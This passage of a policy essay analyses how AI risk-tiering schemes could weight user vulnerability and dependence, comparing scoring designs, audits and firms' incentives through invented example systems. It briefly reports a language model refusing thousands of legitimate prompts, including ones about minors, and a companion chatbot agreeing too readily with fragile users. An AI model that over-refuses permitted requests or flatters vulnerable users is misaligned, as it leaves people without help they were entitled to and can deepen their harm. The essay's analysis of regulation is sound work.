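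We can't tell from one bank how often this happens, and supervisors with limited staff have to visit some firms less than others. Fry explains that leaving lower-risk firms alone is one of the purposes of risk-based regulation. It matters, then, whether anyone checks the ratings. European meat inspection includes such a check, because a sign of danger in an animal or carcass leads to a further examination, so the inspector doesn't rely on the farmer's view of the farm's risk. Even so, according to Fry, countries under the same European food rules measure and evaluate risk in considerably different ways, much as American agencies have done with AI.

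### When the tier depends on vulnerable users

Most of this evidence concerns thresholds based on a firm's size or on how much software influences a decision. A threshold based on how many users are vulnerable would probably invite the same behaviour, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can count the staff of a French factory or ask an employer how it weighs a software score, but if a firm never asked its customers about illness or debt, there may be no record to inspect.

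The New York audits are an early example. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* described clients who collected no data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, then claimed their systems couldn't be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed its applicants were half men and half women, like the population.

Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide an impact ratio below 0.8. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women get through a screening tool, which gives a ratio for women of 0.84. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex, and 15 of them got through. If all 60 were women, the women's success rate would be 57 out of 160, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.71. An audit that leaves out those 60 people would pass the tool even though the true ratio could be below 0.8.

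With vulnerability, the missing group is usually much larger, because most vulnerable customers never tell the firm. Suppose two lenders have the same kinds of customer, about half of whom are vulnerable. One runs a careful survey and reports 45%, while the other counts only the people who have spoken up and reports 8%. If the higher tier starts at 30%, only the lender that ran the survey gets the extra duties, which gives it a reason to stop surveying. Some wealth managers already report no vulnerable clients, even though they have no higher tier to avoid.

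Firms could also stay below a threshold by serving fewer vulnerable users. The employer that did not use its tools for New York jobs did its applicants no obvious harm, since it still considered them for work. But a lender that turned away people with a history of debt or illness to stay in a lower tier would harm the people the higher tier was meant to protect. No firm in the cases above did this, because none of those thresholds depends on who the users are.

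Operators would find it harder to understate how much people depend on them. A benefits office can't plausibly say that its claimants could go elsewhere, and a water company can't hide its monopoly by collecting less data. An operator could still argue about whether its software matters to the decision, as Homeland Security did with ELITE, but an outsider could check that by looking at how staff use the software.

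## How should a tiering scheme weight vulnerability and dependence?

Canada's three points for vulnerable clients can seldom change a system's level. A regulator that wanted to do more could choose among five designs. It could add points for each factor, multiply the score, score the worst-off group, or set a minimum tier for certain services. It could also put dependence on a separate axis that determines what kinds of oversight a system gets, not how much. The same system can be in the bottom tier under one design and the top tier under another.

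Three invented systems show the differences. The scheme multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5. A score under 5 is low, 5 to under 10 is medium, and 10 or more is high. All the numbers are illustrative.

| System | Likelihood | Severity | Can people refuse it? | Average score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shopping recommender | 3 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Low |
| B: companion chatbot | 2 | 5 for 5% of users, 1 for the rest | Yes | 2.4 | Low |
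| C: energy-arrears assistant | 2 | 3 | Not in practice | 6 | Medium |

When A fails, a user sees a coat they don't like. B's failures are just as trivial for most users, but for one in twenty they could feed a delusion or an eating disorder. C sometimes gives customers in debt the wrong information about repayment. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes C does the same harm to everyone, which understates the harm a real arrears assistant would do. Ranked by average harm, B falls below A, the coat recommender.

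### Adding points

The easiest design to explain adds points for vulnerability and dependence. *CORTEX* works roughly this way. It starts from likelihood and impact, applies modifiers for factors such as the sensitivity of the context, and lets the organisation adjust the weights.

Suppose the scheme gives two points if vulnerable people may use the system and two if the service is non-optional. All three systems get the points for vulnerable users, but only C gets the points for dependence. The scores become 5 for A, 4.4 for B and 10 for C. The coat recommender moves up to medium, while B remains low and last.

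This happens because the answer to the question about vulnerable users is yes for almost every mass-market product. Giving every product two points has the same effect as lowering the cutoffs from 5 and 10 to 3 and 8.

A tiering scheme should consider whether vulnerable people fare worse with a particular system, rather than how many of its users are vulnerable. Perhaps half of A's customers are ill, bereaved or short of money, but a bad coat recommendation does them no more harm than it does anyone else. Only 5% of B's users are in danger, so a scheme that gave more points for a larger share of vulnerable users would rank A above B, even though B needs more oversight.

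The points for dependence work better because the answers differ across the three systems. The number of points is still arbitrary, and a non-optional system that scores 2.5 would stay in the low tier.

### Multiplying

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI company's policy, which already multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score between 1 and 64. The longer formula behind it includes how long a hazard lasts, which matters a lot to people who cannot leave. But the evaluators gave the company 0% for defining its method precisely, because they could not tell how it arrived at the score for each component.

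A multiplier of 1.5 for vulnerable users and another 1.5 for non-optional services would give A a score of 4.5, B 3.6 and C 13.5. Saturation is again the problem. A and B both get the multiplier for vulnerable users, so no value of that multiplier can put B ahead of A. Lifting B to the high tier would take a factor of about 4.2, which would also lift A to 12.5.

Multiplying ratings is also questionable in itself. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns quality checks in radiotherapy, gives two objections. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no exact meaning. Very different risks can also get the same score, as when a rare disaster (2 × 5) and a constant nuisance (5 × 2) both score 10. These objections apply to every score in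 this example, so the scores can sort systems roughly but should not decide close cases.

A tiering scheme also needs a formula for combining likelihood and severity. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares several and finds that each changes which risks come first. One gives extra weight to severity. If an assessor squared each user's severity before averaging, A would score 3, B 4.4 and C 18. B would then rank above A without anyone asking about vulnerability, but the regulator would have to redraw the cutoffs.

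### Scoring the worst-off group

A worst-group score uses the likelihood and severity of harm for the people who fare worst. A stays at 3 and C at 6 because their harm is the same for everybody. B rises from 2.4 to 10, which puts it in the high tier.

The design has support in risk theory. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, adapt a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which divides risk into four determinants. For the companion chatbot, they might look like this:

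- **Hazard**, the source of possible harm: the chatbot agrees too readily.
- **Exposure**, what the harm could reach: the user's health and relationships.
- **Vulnerability**, what makes someone susceptible: psychosis, or having nobody else to talk to.
- **Response**, whatever counteracts the risk: a crisis procedure, or staff who review worrying conversations.

In this model, hazard and response determine how likely the harm is, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it is. *AI risk* (2024), which borrows from research on disasters, also argues for separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability, because doing so gives a better understanding of the risk. For example, a firm can seldom cure a user's loneliness, but it can make the chatbot less agreeable.

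If vulnerability is part of severity, a scheme that takes a worst-group score and then multiplies it for vulnerability counts the same fact twice. Suppose a tutoring chatbot has a likelihood of 2, and a severity of 4 for pupils with dyslexia and 1 for everyone else. Its worst-group score is 8, which is medium. A multiplier of 1.5 raises it to 12, which is high, even though the severity of 4 already reflects the pupils' dyslexia. A chatbot with the same likelihood and a severity of 4 for every pupil would stay at 8, despite doing more harm in total.

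It is reasonable to think that harm concentrated on one group is worse than the same harm spread evenly. A scheme that adopts this view should make it explicit and include a separate weight for unfairness.

Dependence can be double-counted as well. An assessor might give C a severity of 3 partly because its customers can't leave, and a later adjustment for non-optional services would count that again. One way to avoid this is to have assessors rate the harm done in one month and account for how long it lasts in a later step.

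A worst-group score ignores the size of the group, so B would score 10 whether the danger affected 5% of its users or one in ten thousand. A regulator could compromise by blending the two scores:

score = (1 − w) × average + w × worst group

For B this gives 2.4 + 7.6w. B is low when w is below about a third, medium above that, and high only when w is 1. A and C don't change. w is a judgement about how much the worst-off should count, and it's useful to have it in one place where people can argue about it.

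*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses another compromise. It tests a model on each item under several conditions, keeps the lowest safety score for that item, and averages those scores. The conditions are not groups of users, but a regulator could do the same with invented client profiles by taking the worst-served profile's score for each question and averaging over the questions.

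Chance also makes the worst group look worse than it is. If an assessor tests ten groups that all fare equally well, and each group's score has a standard error of half a point, the worst group's score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Choosing the groups in advance and retesting the worst one with fresh questions would remove most of this error. The error matters for B, which is exactly at the cutoff.

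### Setting a minimum tier

Instead of adjusting the score, a regulator can decide that certain uses belong in at least a certain tier. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, sort uses of language models like this, though they do it to weight tests of fairness and not to assign oversight. They put nine uses into three harm bands:

| Band | Weight | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment, mental health assessment |
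| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots |

The bands take into account whether the harm is reversible, whether the use mainly affects people at risk, and how quickly the harm arrives. General chatbots are rated mild, partly because users can easily look elsewhere, whereas a chatbot built for mental health support would be rated severe. The bands therefore reflect both vulnerability and dependence to some extent, and nobody has to count vulnerable users.

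B would probably be placed in the mild band because its maker sells it as a friend, not as therapy, although some of its users are as fragile as any clinic's patients. C is easier to classify because an energy supplier's customers clearly depend on it. A minimum tier therefore suits dependence better than vulnerability.

The rule could keep non-optional services out of the low tier, but this would not affect C, which is already medium. Alternatively, it could raise non-optional services by one tier, which would move C to high.

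| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Low (3) | Low (2.4) | Medium (6) |
| Added points | Medium (5) | Low (4.4) | High (10) |
| Multipliers of 1.5 | Low (4.5) | Low (3.6) | High (13.5) |
| Worst-group score | Low (3) | High (10) | Medium (6) |
| Worst-group score, with non-optional services up one tier | Low | High | High |

Moving a deployment up one tier because its users can't leave is a crude substitute for measuring how long faults last. If a fault lasts three times as long for these users, a score of 6 should become 18, but a score of 1 should become 3 and stay low. The one-tier rule would move both up a tier. A water company's chatbot that only gives office opening hours doesn't need medium oversight, so the rule should cover only systems that affect whether people get the service, what they owe or how they can complain.

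Tiering a deployment by whether the service is optional is crude but practical, because that is easy to tell before launch, when nobody knows how long faults will last.

### Letting dependence set the kind of oversight

All the designs so far place systems on what *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) calls a ladder. Its example is a five-level German classification based only on potential for harm, which runs from no special measures to a ban. A regulator can use a ladder to decide how much oversight a system needs, but in the last row of the table, B and C are both high and the same extra checks would not suit both.

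Several German groups have published matrices that use dependence as a second axis. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a foundation, plots the intensity of potential harm against how dependent the affected people are. A tool from IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, uses similar axes but plots each capability of a system separately. That would help with C, since explaining a bill is very different from passing an account to debt collectors.

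Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, go furthest in tying the matrix to particular checks. Their axes are potential harm and the scope for "agency loss", the gap between what a system does and what the people affected could legitimately expect of it. That scope is greater if people can't switch or can't judge the results for themselves, or if the system is complex or fully automated. They treat state systems that nobody can opt out of as a special case.

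They then match kinds of accountability to examples:

- A service that posts customers clothes to suit their taste needs hardly any regulation, because customers can see at once whether it works and go elsewhere if it doesn't.
- Adverts in a search engine need outside testing of what the system produces.
- Hiring software needs someone to verify what it aims for, including whether it discriminates.
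- Software that detects cancer needs a full audit and decisions that an investigator can trace.

A further class covers systems that nobody should use at all. Each kind of accountability is also stricter than the one before, so the framework is still partly a ranking.

A second axis can do harm if low dependence counts in a system's favour. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* puts an opaque dating app in the green area of its matrix, because users risk no physical or financial damage and chose the app freely. B's users also chose it freely, including the 15-year-old who talks to it every evening, so dependence should only ever add checks.

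The natural check for vulnerability is to monitor results by subgroup, backed by tests with simulated users before launch. B makes no decisions that a user could appeal, and someone who is growing attached to it thinks everything is fine. An outside auditor could help, but only by looking at results for the users most at risk. A firm can do much of this without restricting anyone, which avoids most of the worry about paternalism.

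For C, subgroup monitoring is useful but not enough. It might tell the supplier that ill customers get fewer repayment plans, and the supplier could ignore that without losing a single one of them. Three other checks do some of the work that competition would otherwise do:

| Check | What it replaces | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| A human route | Going to another provider for help | The member of staff can change the result, and customers can reach them without getting past the chatbot |
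| Appeal | The threat of leaving | A successful appeal makes the supplier look for other customers with the same problem |
| Outside audit | The fall in sales that would warn managers | The auditor chooses the cases and publishes the findings |

Audit frequency matters more when people can't leave. If faults start at random times, the next audit catches each one, and the operator fixes it at once, a fault lasts on average half the interval between audits, which is six months with yearly audits and six weeks with quarterly ones. Quarterly audits would therefore cut the damage to about a quarter of what it would be with yearly audits. Real audits miss some faults, so faults would last longer than this, but the ratio is a reasonable guide.

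A regulator that gives C these three checks and also moves it up a tier may be counting dependence twice, if the higher tier contains the same checks. Moving non-optional services up a tier is the best available option when a scheme has only one set of tiers. If the regulator is free to choose, the separate axis is probably better, because it gives C the checks it lacks without adding those meant for B.

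### What if it costs too much?

Scoring each group separately takes more work than scoring an average. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that measuring probability can mean examining huge numbers of records or running long simulations, which small and medium-sized companies can least afford.

They also describe an approach that takes less work, called severity-first. The assessor rates severity, sets aside systems that could not do serious harm, and estimates likelihood only for the rest. They argue that the AI Act implicitly follows this order. With a severity threshold of 3 for the worst-off group, A drops out and the money goes to B and C. An assessor who started with likelihood, using the same threshold, would keep A and drop the other two. Severity-first also avoids a problem with expected-risk scores, which can rate a catastrophic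 but unlikely harm as minimal.

The saving is smaller for C because appeals and a staffed phone line cost money every month. An energy supplier can afford them more easily than a housing association with 400 homes, so a regulator might let small operators share an appeals body.

### What if firms withdraw the service?

A debt charity placed in the high tier may switch off its chatbot, and its clients may end up with no help. Language models can fail users in a similar way, because refusing is the easiest way to avoid a harmful answer. In one of Mekky and colleagues' mental health tests, Meta's LLaMA 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts. It blocked legitimate prompts when they described the person as a minor or a teenager, and its score fell by 35 points for prompts about minors. Newer models may do better, but firms face the same temptation to avoid harm by withholding help.

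Part of the remedy is to count refusals as failures. *HALF* lowers a model's score when it refuses, because a refusal leaves an empty answer. A worst-group score should also penalize refusals, so that a system can't reach a lower tier by turning vulnerable people away.

Ferrigno and colleagues add a step after the risk score in which the assessor weighs the system's benefits against its possible harm. For the charity, that means comparing the chatbot with what clients would have without it. A flawed chatbot with good monitoring may be safer than a three-week wait for an adviser, but it may not be safer than a phone line that somebody answers.

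The objection that oversight duties will lead providers to withdraw tools is weaker for services they must offer. An energy supplier can switch off its arrears assistant, but it must still deal with customers in arrears, so the regulator can ask what will replace the assistant before that happens. Even so, some small organisations will withdraw useful tools under any scheme with real duties, and nobody has measured how many.

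### What if firms stop looking?

The New York audits suggest that firms classifying their own systems have left out inconvenient data. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "risk hacking". For example, a firm can collect little data, observe no harm, and report the probability of harm as zero.

Another is to choose a convenient event to measure. Suppose one in 10,000 of B's conversations goes badly wrong. Someone who chats five times a day has 1,825 conversations a year, so if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 17%. The regulator should therefore fix the unit, and harm per user per year is a sensible one because it also captures harm that builds up over repeated use.

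A tiering scheme can deal with the missing data by scoring the upper end of the plausible range instead of the best estimate, an option Gasiola and colleagues mention for cautious assessors. This gives firms a reason to test more, because further tests without a failure lower the upper end and therefore the score. A firm that runs 30 simulated conversations with vulnerable users and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. After 300 conversations without a failure, this upper bound falls to about 1%.

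Firms could still write easy tests, so a regulator or an outside body would need to write the profiles, keep some secret and change them regularly. A scheme also should not lower a firm's score because the firm has no record of vulnerable customers. Unless the firm has good evidence otherwise, the assessor should assume that vulnerable people make up the same share of its customers as of the population it serves.

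### Who should set the weights?

Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their 3:2:1 weights contain value judgements. Hospitals, schools and regulators could reasonably choose other weights, and Mekky and colleagues encourage users to change them and recalculate. This suits a hospital choosing a model for itself, but in a regulatory scheme the firm would be choosing the weights that decide its own duties. *CORTEX*'s tunable weights have the same drawback. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving the method to providers and deployers could put systems in too low a class.

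The regulator should therefore set the weights and publish them. It also has to decide which error it is more willing to accept. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes the choice as between putting harmless systems in the high-risk class and leaving dangerous ones out. No calculation can settle this, because the first error burdens firms and the second harms users.

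People who would bear the harm should have a say, and they can give it by ranking harms without assigning numbers to them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses severity levels that stakeholders define and that only need to be in the right order, on the grounds that the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be measurable. A panel of people who have been in energy debt could probably agree that a winter without heating is worse than a wrong bill, but would struggle to say how many times worse. Their ranking can set the severity levels, while the regulator remains accountable for the cutoffs.

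It is worth checking whether a weight changes anything before spending months arguing about it. *HALF* reports that its weights substantially reordered the eight models it tested, but its unweighted figures don't match its published scores. The plain average of Claude 4's twelve scores is about 61, not the 76 in the paper. When the rankings are recalculated from the published scores, the weighting swaps o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini in second and third place, swaps the last two models, and leaves the rest where they were.

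A regulator could run this check on a few dozen real systems and publish the tier of each under several sets of weights. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* similarly lets readers change how much a model's capability counts towards its score and see the result. A person needs to review any system whose tier changes with the weights, as B's does with w.

### Revising the weights

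The first set of weights will be partly guesswork, so the scheme needs a way to correct them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares new AI products with 2,034 recorded incidents. The tool adds new incidents every month but changes its criteria in a separate step. The original criteria had no category for vulnerable groups. The researchers added one, along with 12 other criteria, after 21 people had tried the tool and commented on it.

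A regulator would do well to collect results all the time but change the weights only on fixed dates and with published reasons, so that firms can plan. Those results would need to include more than incident records, since vulnerable people are less likely to report harm.

Each weight is a prediction that a regulator can test with outcome data. Suppose the regulator puts services that people can't leave one tier higher, on the assumption that their faults last three times as long as faults in other services. After two years, it could measure how long each fault lasted before the operator fixed it. If the typical fault lasted two months in services that people can leave and three months in those they can't, the adjustment is probably too strong. The weight for the worst-off group depends instead on how much more often vulnerable users come to harm than others using the same system.

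The comparison can mislead because, if the high tier works, its systems will do little harm and may look as though they never belonged there. The three-month figure might be short because the extra audits are working. Systems just below a cutoff are a better guide to what would happen without the duties.

The low tier has the opposite problem, because light oversight produces few records of harm. The regulator could audit a small random sample of low-tier systems each year as if they were high-tier. If it checked 50 and found serious harm to a vulnerable group in five, that would suggest that about one in ten low-tier systems is in the wrong tier. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but even that range is more than anyone knows about these systems now.
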